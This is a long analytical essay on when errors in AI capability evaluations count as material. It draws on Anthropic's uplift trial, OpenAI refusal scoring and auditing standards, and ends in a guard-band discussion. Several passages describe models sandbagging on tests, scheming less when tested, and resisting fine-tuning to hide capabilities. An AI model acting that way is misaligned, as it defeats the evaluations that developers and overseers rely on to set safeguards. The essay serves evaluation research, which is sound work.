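# When an error in an AI capability evaluation is material, and how to judge it if the elicitation gap is unknown

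## What does a capability evaluation decide, and how can it go wrong?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Developers and some outside groups run these tests on new models, usually before release. They test for skills that could help somebody do great harm, such as making biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems, or carrying out AI research without human help. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would make a model too risky without further safeguards. The evaluation is meant to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, the developer then uses the result to decide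 on safeguards and further development.

Evaluators cannot watch a model help with a real attack. They instead measure something related and infer the threat from it, and most problems arise in that inference.

### From a threat to an action

Help for a novice who wants a biological weapon makes a good example, because Anthropic described one such evaluation in detail in its 2025 system card for two models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. (A system card is the report that a developer issues with a new model.)

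A capability evaluation starts from a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, by what route, and where they would get stuck. In Anthropic's scenario, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, try to obtain and release a biological agent, which takes many steps, any of which can fail. The capability threshold follows from the scenario, and here it is the ability to help such people significantly, compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2023.

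Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use a proxy task instead. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans against a rubric. Anthropic also needed a cutoff, the test score that represents the threshold. It measured uplift, which is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. At an uplift of 2.8 or less, the risk would stay acceptable, and at 5 or more, the model would add significant risk. A result between 2.8 and 5 is not enough on its own to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

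A score also depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, more computing time or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Evaluators often use a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. They run it inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory during a test and limits its time and tokens (the units of text a model processes). In its automated biology tests, Anthropic used harnesses, and helpful-only versions where it had them. Its staff also studied the failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. Participants in the planning trial could switch on extended reasoning and a research tool but got no hints on using either.

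The control group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Both figures are below the lower mark of 2.8, so both models would have passed if the mark were applied mechanically. Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4. It judged the Opus 4 figure too close to the mark, and Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who had spent three days probing the models for dangerous help, saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in parts of the pathway. Anthropic reached its decision by judging several results together, and those results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, it counts a score under 50% as grounds for clearance and a score over 80% as a sign that the model has crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the range that calls for more evaluation.

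The developer then acts, which might mean delaying the release, limiting access to vetted customers, or adding protections. Anthropic released Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related output, monitoring for attempts to get round the filters, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model's capabilities required them.

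The whole procedure rests on assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out explicitly. Three of them apply to a model that already exists:

- Threat modelling is comprehensive, so that no serious route to harm has escaped the evaluators.
- The proxy task is valid, so that performance on it tracks performance on the real thing.
- Elicitation is adequate, so that a failure reflects the model and not the tester's effort.

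Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, many of which they think nobody can currently justify well. A developer who wants today's result to cover a future model must also assume that weaker warning-sign abilities exist and are measurable, and that a test will catch them before the dangerous abilities arrive. In their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they object that the warning signs and the dangerous abilities could appear together if one underlying improvement produced both.

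### What a low score leaves open

A model that completes a task unaided can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor prompt, lacked a tool, refused, or failed on purpose, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an evaluation can establish a lower bound on capability but not an upper one, because there is no principled method for telling whether elicitation was as good as it could be.

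The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could reach with the best effort relevant to the threat. That effort depends on the adversary. A novice with common tools and a few known tricks for getting round refusals will get less out of a model than a state laboratory that has stolen the weights and can fine-tune them. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the adversary in the scenario could realistically achieve. It also warns that users find better prompts and tools after release, sometimes within months, so a developer may need to allow for this or treat the result as valid for a limited time.

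Developers do make rule-out claims, which state that a model is below a threshold. Most of the evaluations in Anthropic's card are meant to support such claims, and Anthropic wrote there that a model's failure to reach certain targets lets it "confidently determine" that the capabilities of concern are absent. Barnett and Thiergart would not accept that as a general statement, but the two positions are closer on misuse by humans. There, the evaluator needs only good reason to think that attackers will get no more out of the model than the evaluator did, and does not need to know the model's true maximum. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this could work in principle if evaluators have better access to the model than attackers and the weights stay secure, but they think current evaluations fall short. When experts repeatedly fail to elicit a capability, that is still some evidence that the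 model lacks it, and the strength of the evidence depends on their effort. The argument is weakest for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

A high score also needs to be qualified, because it shows that the model can do the tested task, but shows that it could carry out the threat only to the extent that the task is a sound proxy for it.

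### Five kinds of error

The score can mislead because of sampling noise, faulty tasks or grading, weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance by the model, or a proxy task that does not represent the threat.

Sampling noise is chance variation in the participants, questions and attempts, and it can raise or lower a result. In Anthropic's planning trial, the groups were small, and the reported averages for the control group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have given an uplift of 2.8, right at the lower mark. Adding participants would reduce this error but not the other four.

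Faulty tasks and grading can also move a score in either direction, since rejecting correct answers lowers it and leaked answers raise it. Anthropic found some leakage in a set of computational biology tasks meant to test analysis of something new, where models could score very high by searching the literature or recalling it from training. On a separate test with 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17 and an older, generally weaker model beat them on 18. Anthropic put little trust in these scores because human graders had produced them. Unequal conditions also distort results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI corrected a biology score for its GPT-6 Astra model from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the evaluator had left web search on for Astra and off for the models in the comparison.

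Weak elicitation lowers the result, and the effect can be large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test on which GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% once other researchers had built better software around it. Refusals are a common cause of low scores, and the same Infobae report gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology research, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no additional training, but OpenAI changed what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. To allow for ability that safety training may hide, OpenAI then counted every Rosalind refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 85.0%. OpenAI's indicative cutoff for "High" capability on that test is 80%, so Rosalind reached it only when refusals counted as correct.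 That method presumably overstates the model's ability, since it would have got some of those questions wrong.

For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models for developers, left refused responses out of the score and also tested a variant without biological safeguards. Neither method guarantees that the score reflects the model's maximum capability. Anthropic found that its finished models outscored their helpful-only versions on one of its virology tasks, although one would expect the reverse if refusals were the only obstacle.

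Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, also lowers the result. For instance, a model might recognise a test of hacking skill and do badly on it, and the developer would then put weaker security in place than the model warrants. Better prompts and tools can correct weak elicitation but may not correct sandbagging, because the model is underperforming deliberately. Fine-tuning may reveal the ability where humans can supply training examples, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that it would work for skills beyond human experience. The Frontier Model Forum treats an unexpectedly low score as a reason for further testing, because the cause may be a faulty set-up or sandbagging.

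The last kind of error is in the proxy task itself. A 2025 call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gives the standard requirement, called construct validity, that high scores should go with high performance in the real domain and low scores with poor performance. In biology, two proxies for the same threat gave different results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI help had no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. Someone who treated success at writing protocols as success in the laboratory would have overstated the danger.

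A lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier in the laboratory trial. SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. The trial used models from mid-2025, and better advice could change the outcome, so the trial may overstate how much a lack of hands-on skill protects against misuse and how far written tests exaggerate the risk. SecureBio put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%, though that test is also a proxy, made up of questions. Some newer proxies are closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one, still a simulation, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three benign stand-in organisms.

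A proxy can also understate the danger. Attackers may take a route that nobody modelled, or combine two models that each fail alone. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a model might later use other, newer models as tools, and lists too much trust in evaluations as a hazard. Checking one developer's proxy against another's is hard at present because, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out, methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies.

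Noise and bad grading can raise or lower a score, while weak elicitation and sandbagging can only lower it. An error of unknown size is therefore more likely to understate a model's ability on the tested task than to overstate it, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, such as leaked answers. The proxy problem is a separate source of error, which may add to the understatement or cancel it.

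### Two wrong findings

These errors matter because they can lead a developer to either of two wrong findings. In the first, the developer clears a dangerous model and releases it with ordinary protections. People who mean harm then get help that the framework was meant to prevent, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone exploits it. Some of the damage is irreversible, because the developer can later add a filter to its own service but not to weights that it has published or that someone has stolen.

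In the second, the developer restricts a harmless model. Legitimate users have questions refused, and the developer takes on added computing, security work, customer vetting and perhaps months of delay. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 measures may sometimes block legitimate queries. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly put benign biology prompts to models from ten developers. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of them until early November, when the share jumped to 57%. These figures give an idea of how much help students and researchers would lose to a needless restriction, though they do not show that anyone restricted that model wrongly, since a dangerous model may need strict filters.

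Most people in the field think missing a dangerous capability is worse than restricting a safe model, at least where mass-casualty weapons are concerned. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability has greater consequences than running additional tests. That is surely right, but additional tests are a much smaller burden than a restriction that lasts for months. A better argument for caution is that a restriction is easier to undo than the harm from a missed danger. Anthropic, for example, kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further work showed that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

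The closer a score is to a mark, the smaller the error needed to produce a wrong finding. Opus 4's uplift would have reached the lower mark if it had been about a tenth higher, while Sonnet 4's would have needed to be about two thirds higher.

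## When does an error count as material?

A small error near a cutoff can do more damage than a large one far from it, so size alone doesn't determine how much an error matters. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades. They call an error in a company's accounts material if it is serious enough to matter to the people who rely on those accounts, and courts, regulators and standard-setters have all tried to say when an error is that serious.

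AI evaluators have borrowed the word "material" without agreeing on a definition. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors to check AI companies' safety claims, and hope that the most thorough audits could one day rule out "materially significant deception". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the phrase "materially undermined". Any definition for capability evaluations is provisional for now, and auditing is the best place to find its components.

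### How auditors decide

The American legal test for materiality comes from a dispute over a takeover. In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of TSC Industries, proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets with its own securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement left out facts about National's influence over TSC and about the terms. An appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), found this too loose, because managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

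Northway did not have to prove that anybody would have voted differently. The Court thought nobody could establish this with certainty. It wanted doubts resolved in favour of the shareholders, because the rule exists to protect them and management controls what the statement contains.

Part of the dispute was over which baseline to use. National was paying partly in warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants traded at $5.25, but the investment bank that had judged the offer fair valued them at about $3.50. By the appeals court's calculation, the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies started from the share prices on the day they set the terms, and still arrived at 14%. The Supreme Court left the matter for trial. AI evaluators have the same problem whenever they report a ratio. Anthropic's uplift figure,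 for example, depends as much on the control group as on the group that had the model.

Courts judge an error after somebody has found it, whereas auditors have to plan their search beforehand. Under the *International Standard on Auditing 320* (IAASB, 2010), an error is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of the accounts' users. The auditor turns this definition into a sum of money, for instance 5% of a manufacturer's pre-tax profit, and then works to a lower sum, called performance materiality. With a profit of $10 million, the first sum would be $500,000 and the second might be $350,000. The difference allows for errors that the auditor misses and for small ones that add up.

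Auditors also sort the errors they do find by how well they know them. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), issued by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, defines a misstatement as a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. It distinguishes three types:

- A factual misstatement is one about which there is no doubt.
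- A judgmental misstatement arises when the auditor considers the managers' estimate, or their choice of method, unreasonable.
- A projected misstatement is the auditor's best estimate for a whole set of transactions, based on errors in a sample.

Capability evaluations can also contain factual, judgmental and projected errors. OpenAI corrected a factual error in GPT-6 Astra's biology score. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers for GPT-Rosalind-6, while SecureBio leaves them out, and the choice between these methods is a matter of judgment. An evaluator makes a projection if they read 50 of 500 failed attempts, find that a broken tool caused five of them, and conclude that it caused about 50 in all. The elicitation gap doesn't fit any of these categories well. It is closest to a projection, but the evaluator has no sample of the best possible prompts and tools to project from.

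The auditor records every error that is not "clearly trivial", a far lower threshold than materiality, and asks the managers to correct them all. If the recorded errors approach the materiality figure, the auditor has to reconsider the audit plan, because undetected errors could push the total above it.

An error below 5% can still be material, though companies have been tempted to treat such errors as harmless. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a company that has overstated its net income by 4%. The bulletin gives the view of the US securities regulator's staff and is not a formal rule. The staff disagree with management and the auditor, who conclude that the error is immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. They accept the percentage as a first step, but say that relying on it alone has no basis in law or the accounting literature. A smaller error may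 well be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, raises managers' bonuses, or affects whether the company is complying with a loan covenant.

Leaving room for judgment also lets managers excuse large errors. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson) examines letters between companies and the SEC about such errors. In most of the cases, managers had called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in several periods. These errors had drawn the regulator's attention, so they may not be typical, but they show that the people responsible for an error can find reasons to dismiss it when the test isn't fixed in advance.

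### Why a capability threshold is like a loan covenant

A loan covenant is a condition that a borrower promises to keep, for example that annual profit will stay above $10 million. If the borrower breaks it, the lender may be able to demand repayment. Suppose a company with this covenant reports a profit of $10.1 million and the correct figure is $9.9 million. The error is only about 2%, but correcting it puts the company in default. If the company had earned $20 million, an error five times as large would not have affected whether it met the covenant.

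Capability thresholds work in much the same way. Somebody draws the line in advance, and crossing it has consequences, so a reader needs to know which side the model is on more than the exact score. According to Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and this triggered stronger protections. (With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic acted before it had settled whether the model was over the line.)

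A threshold like this also gives people near it a reason to influence the result. A borrower just short of the required profit has a reason to adjust its figures upward, and a developer whose model scores just under a cutoff has a reason to stop improving its prompts. The SEC staff write that intent does not by itself make a misstatement material, but can be significant evidence that it is, since managers who adjust a figure presumably believe it matters to someone. Similarly, if a developer knowingly ran a weak test, that could be evidence that the resulting error is material.

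The resemblance is weaker in two respects. First, a covenant usually sets a number, whereas a capability threshold is usually described in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definitions, under which a "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. Deciding whether a model fits those definitions takes more judgment than checking a test score against a cutoff. Second, a covenant is an agreement with a lender, while a developer typically writes the threshold, runs the test and decides what to do. The same assessment gave OpenAI's framework 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because only an internal group approves them.

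### Four candidate definitions

There are at least four ways to turn these ideas into a definition for AI evaluations:

- Under a cutoff test, an error is material if correcting it would move the score to the other side of the cutoff.
- Under an action test, it is material if correcting it would change what the developer does.
- Under a justification test, it is material if it removes the grounds for the finding, even if the finding may be true.
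- Under a reader test, it is material if correcting it would change what a reader relies on.

Three invented cases show where they differ. Suppose a developer restricts access to any model that scores at least 60% on a test of hacking skill. One model scored 15%, but would have scored 35% if the harness had not cut its attempts short. Another scored 58%, but would have scored 61% if the grader had not rejected some correct answers. A third scored 55% because a missing tool, a short time limit and some refusals each lowered its score by two points. Fixing any one fault would raise the score to 57%, and fixing all three would raise it to 61%.

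| | Large error far from the cutoff (15% to 35%) | Small error close to it (58% to 61%) | Three small errors (55% to 61%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff test | Not material | Material | Material only together |
| Action test | Not material, unless the developer also acts on lower scores | Material, unless the developer has already restricted the model | Material only together, with the same exception |
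| Justification test | Material until somebody reruns the test | Material | Material together |
| Reader test | Probably material | Material | Material together |

The case with three small errors is the easiest to get wrong. An evaluator who examines each fault separately will dismiss all three, and the finding will still be false. Auditors use performance materiality partly to guard against this, but errors in accounts are sums of money that add up, whereas faults in an evaluation interact. An attempt that ran out of time might have failed anyway because of the missing tool, in which case the combined effect is smaller than the sum. If a task needs both the tool and the extra time, fixing both gains a lot even though fixing either one alone gains nothing. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the test with every known fault repaired.

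The cutoff test is the simplest to apply, but it works only if the score alone determines the decision. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both scored below the lower mark for uplift, yet Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4. If an error had lowered Opus 4's score to Sonnet 4's, the score would have stayed on the same side of the mark, but Anthropic might have been more inclined to clear the model. It might not have been, since Deloitte's staff had their own reasons for concern. The action test would count such an error as material if it changed the decision.

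The action test misses errors that a developer has already taken precautions against. If someone had discovered that Opus 4's uplift was really above the lower mark, the protections would have stayed as they were, but the correction would still have mattered because it would have weakened the case for removing them later. A more basic problem is that the test's result depends on the developer's intentions. If a developer intends to release its model whatever the result, no error will change what it does, so all of its errors would be immaterial under a literal action test.

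The justification test is whether the developer was entitled to its conclusion. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors who can't share their test materials even in confidence could still mention a result as context, but could not use it to support a claim that a model is below a threshold. The claim might well be true, but readers couldn't judge its grounds. I expect most scientists would find this principle attractive.

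It is hard to decide how much justification to require for the assumption that elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify it well. If a good justification were required, almost every rule-out claim would already be unsupported, and evaluators would have no way to tell the serious errors from the rest.

The reader test is closest to *TSC*, and it is the only one that clearly counts the jump from 15% to 35% as material, because someone forecasting the next model's abilities would interpret the two scores very differently. But the Supreme Court had in mind a shareholder deciding how to vote. The readers of a system card include officials, insurers, customers, rival developers and biosecurity specialists, who have no decision in common. Almost any error could matter to one of them, so the test would produce the flood of trivial information that the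 Court wanted to avoid.

### The case for a working definition

The most useful definition combines the cutoff and action tests, and replaces the score with the threshold finding. An error is material if correcting it would change that finding or the action that follows from it.

A finding can be "below the threshold", "above it" or "undetermined", as in Anthropic's middle range for uplift, and a move from "below" to "undetermined" counts as a change. This covers much of what the justification test gets right, because a developer whose evidence no longer holds up can no longer claim that its model is below the threshold. The relevant action is the one that the developer's framework attaches to the finding, regardless of what the developer already planned to do. The evaluator has to consider errors both individually and together.

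Errors in opposite directions need particular care. If leaked answers raised a score by four points and a missing tool lowered it by four, the corrected score might equal the reported one. Under the FRC standard, auditors may sometimes offset errors within a single account balance, but only after considering the risk of further undetected errors. The SEC staff are especially wary of offsetting an estimated error against one that can be measured precisely. In an AI evaluation, the effects of weak elicitation and of a proxy task that exaggerates the danger may both be rough guesses, which give an evaluator no reason to think that the two cancel.

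The main argument for the definition is that it follows from the purpose of the test, since the developer most needs to find errors that would change its decision about safeguards. The definition also counts errors that led to a needless restriction as well as those that cleared a dangerous model. Finally, it leaves the developer less room for excuses. If the framework states the cutoff and the consequence beforehand, an outsider can check whether correcting an error would move the result across the cutoff and change the consequence. That check is harder if materiality depends on an open-ended judgment about what matters in the circumstances.

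A high bar for materiality is reasonable here because a framework is supposed to specify in advance what follows from each finding. The Supreme Court did not require anyone to show that a vote would have changed, but it was dealing with shareholders whose votes nobody could reconstruct. One could still object that the stakes here are greater than in a takeover and call for a lower bar. Evaluators could keep the high bar and still disclose lesser errors by following auditors' practice of recording every error that isn't clearly trivial, so that readers with other purposes can use the list.

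Sometimes nobody knows whether correcting the error would change the finding. The Court resolved doubts in favour of the people the rule protects, who here are the potential victims of an attack. Applied literally, that would make every low score suspect, since some elicitation gap is always possible. But the Court also rejected "might" as a standard, and a bare possibility should not be enough here either. It helps to calculate how large the gap would have to be to change the finding, and then to ask whether a gap of that size is plausible.

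### Where the definition is weak

The definition does not account for trends. Suppose that the previous model scored 12% on the hacking test. A reported score of 15% suggests that little has changed, while a corrected score of 35% suggests that the next model could come close to the 60% cutoff, so the developer would want to start work on safeguards now. Under the definition, the error is immaterial unless the framework ties some action, such as earlier retesting, to rapid progress. Auditing standards handle this better. Both the SEC bulletin and the FRC standard say that a small error can be material if it masks a trend, although the FRC adds that this alone does not decide the question. The FRC also lists an accounting policy that makes little difference this year but is likely to matter in future years. A harness that cuts attempts short is a similar problem, because it may lower a weak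 model's score only slightly but a stronger model's score a great deal.

The definition also depends on well-chosen thresholds. If a model becomes dangerous at 40% on the hacking test but the developer has set the cutoff at 60%, an error that hides a rise from 30% to 50% is immaterial by definition, and an evaluator who applies the definition correctly will miss the danger. A developer could even make its errors immaterial by raising the cutoff. The IAASB standard partly addresses this problem for auditors by requiring them to revise the materiality figure when they learn something that would have led them to choose a different one at the start. Evaluators could likewise reconsider dismissed errors whenever new evidence about the threat changes the threshold or the cutoff.

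Finally, under this definition, an error can be immaterial by luck. Suppose two developers use the same broken harness and both report 15%. When they repair it, one model scores 35% and the other 65%. Only the second developer made a material error, although both were equally careless and neither had good grounds for its finding. Accountants deal with this by judging a company's internal controls, the arrangements meant to prevent or catch errors, separately from its figures. They can call a flaw in those controls a material weakness. The FRC standard also warns that a misstatement caused by a breakdown in controls is evidence that there may be others. An evaluator who finds a broken harness should therefore report it as a failure of the testing process and check what else it has affected, even if the corrected score does not change the finding.

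### Where the comparison with accounts fails

An auditor who doubts a figure can usually check invoices, bank statements and contracts, but no such record exists of what a model can do. The evaluator can only try harder to elicit the ability, without learning how much remains unelicited. Even fine-tuning may not settle the question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that advanced systems may be able to resist fine-tuning in order to conceal their capabilities, or may solve tasks using strategies that the training examples don't contain.

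The quantity being measured can also change. A company's profit for 2024 stays the same even if the accountants later find that they got it wrong, but what people can get out of a model grows as they find better prompts and tools. Gomez and colleagues say that assurance about a model degrades quickly for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. An error can therefore be immaterial on the day of the test and become material later.

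Some figures in company accounts resemble an elicitation gap, such as the likely cost of an undecided lawsuit. The accounting literature quoted by the SEC staff allows larger errors in these figures. An error that would be material in a company's unpaid bills, which it can count, may be trivial in an estimate of its legal liabilities. This is reasonable for investors, who know that the estimate is rough and can allow for it. It would be a bad rule for capability evaluations, because the less a developer knew about its model, the larger the error it could dismiss. Weak elicitation and sandbagging also push the score in the same direction, so a reader can't assume that the errors will average out. Performance materiality is a better model for evaluations, since it allows for undetected errors by leaving a larger margin below the threshold.

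## How can materiality be judged when the gap is unknown?

When choosing the width of that margin, an evaluator can often judge whether an elicitation gap is material without knowing how much ability the test has missed.

### The break-even gap

A simple equation separates what the evaluator knows from what they don't:

*attainable score = measured score + elicitation gap + other error*

The attainable score is what the model would get with the best elicitation effort relevant to the threat, on a fairly graded test with no sampling noise. The elicitation gap here is how much weak elicitation or sandbagging lowers the score, so it is never negative. The last term covers sampling noise and faulty tasks or grading, and it can be positive or negative. The equation leaves out poor proxy tasks because they affect what a score means for the threat rather than the score itself.

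The break-even gap is the cutoff minus the measured score, after the evaluator has corrected any errors of known size. If a model scores 45% and the cutoff is 60%, the break-even gap is 15 points. Leaving noise aside, any elicitation gap larger than that would put the model above the cutoff and change the finding. A gap of 20 points would have the same effect on the finding as one of 50, so the evaluator only needs to judge how likely the gap is to exceed 15 points.

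*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a model's behaviour. In its example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is no more than 10%. The claim fails if tests suppress scheming by more than five percentage points. The example assumes other evidence that the suppression is about 20 points, which would put the real rate at 25%. Far less precise evidence would still defeat the claim, as long as it showed that the suppression was more than five points.

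### A worked example

In this invented example, a model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks, and the cutoff is 60%. If the tasks are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100), or about 5 points. The grading is sound, so the only possible errors are this noise and an elicitation gap. After looking at how the test was run, the evaluator gives a 50% probability to no gap, 35% to a gap of 10 points and 15% to a gap of 20 points. Three sizes are enough to show the method, though real gaps can be any size.

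To simplify the calculation, assume that chance errors follow a bell curve (the normal approximation) and that the evaluator considered every score equally likely before the test (a flat prior). The evaluator's beliefs about the attainable score should then follow a bell curve centred on the measured score plus the gap.

| Elicitation gap | Best estimate of attainable score | Chance that it passes 60% | Probability of this gap | Contribution to the total |
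|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 45% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 55% | 15.9% | 35% | 5.6% |
| 20 points | 65% | 84.1% | 15% | 12.6% |

For example, if the gap is 10 points, the best estimate of the attainable score is 55%, one standard error below the cutoff. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard error above its centre, so the chance of passing the cutoff with this gap is about 16%. Adding the contributions from all the possible gaps gives an overall chance of about 18%.

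More than two thirds of that chance comes from the 20-point gap, the least likely of the three, so correcting for the average gap can be misleading. The average is 6.5 points, which would raise the score to 51.5%. If the evaluator then allowed only for sampling noise, the chance of passing the cutoff would appear to be about 4.5%, a quarter of the true figure.

Adding tasks wouldn't help much either. Four times as many tasks would halve the standard error but lower the chance only from 18% to about 15.5%. Even with no noise, the chance would still be 15%, the probability of the 20-point gap.

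The probability of a 20-point gap is also the input that people are most likely to dispute. Suppose the evaluator varies it from 0 to 30%, keeps the probability of a 10-point gap at 35%, and adjusts the probability of no gap to compensate. The chance that the attainable score passes the cutoff then ranges from about 6% to 31%. If the developer has said that it will tolerate a 5% risk of being wrong, the chance exceeds that tolerance across the whole range, so the dispute doesn't need to be settled. If the tolerance is 10%, the answer depends on whether the probability of a 20-point gap is above about 5%. People may still disagree about that, but it is a much narrower question than how good the elicitation was.

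A known error can matter even if the corrected score stays below the cutoff, because correcting it changes the break-even gap. If the grader rejected four correct answers, correcting the error raises the score to 49% and shrinks the break-even gap to 11 points. With the original gap probabilities, the chance of passing the cutoff rises from 18% to about 30%.

### Where the probabilities come from

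Repeating the same test gives no information about the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove a version of this for behaviour. One imaginary model shows a behaviour in every test and never in ordinary use, while another shows it half the time in both. An evaluator who averages over equal numbers of test-like and ordinary settings gets 50% for both models, however many runs they do. In the worked example, a model with no gap and a model with a 20-point gap could both score 45% every time if the evaluator kept using the same prompts and tools.

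A different kind of effort is more informative, such as bringing in a second team with new prompts, better software or permission to fine-tune. If that team finds no improvement, how much this should lower the odds of a large gap depends on how much more often the procedure succeeds when there is something to find than when there isn't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, its result provides no evidence either way, despite the high success rate.

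The same reasoning applies to the gap. Suppose a strong second team would detect a 20-point gap 90% of the time, and would wrongly report one 10% of the time when the gap was smaller. If the team reports no such gap, the probability of a 20-point gap drops from 15% to about 2%, and the chance that the attainable score passes the cutoff drops from 18% to 8%. If a weak team with the same false-report rate but only a 20% chance of detecting the gap reported none, the chance of passing the cutoff would drop only to 17%. "A second team found nothing" could describe either result, so evaluators need to say how likely the team was to find a gap of the size that matters. They could test this by giving the team a model with a deliberately hidden ability.

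Kaur's calculation assumes that the attempts are roughly independent. But five teams with the same toolkit may all miss the same thing, and a model that sandbags could defeat all five in the same way. Multiplying their probabilities of failure would then make a large gap look far less likely than it is.

Some of the probabilities have to come from expert judgment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a method from the non-profit SaferAI for estimating how much an AI model helps an attacker. It combines Delphi studies, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's, with estimates from simulated experts and Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of values from the range the experts consider possible, where the worked example used three. For biological attacks, there is little history to check the estimates against, and the experts must reason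 about events that have never happened. Simulation doesn't improve their guesses, but its output may look exact, so evaluators should also show how much the answer changes when the inputs change, as with the 6% to 31% above.

### Guard bands

Factories and weights-and-measures inspectors have long left a margin for measurement error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to decide whether a product meets a limit when the measurement is uncertain. If an inspector accepts everything that measures within the limit, an accepted item that measures right at the limit has about a 50% chance of being outside it. The inspector can reduce this risk by accepting only items that measure inside the limit by some distance, called the guard band.

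A common default for the guard band is two standard uncertainties (for the hacking test, two standard errors), which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting an item to at most 2.3%. On the hacking test the band would be 10 points, so the developer would clear any model that scored 50% or less, including the one that scored 45%.

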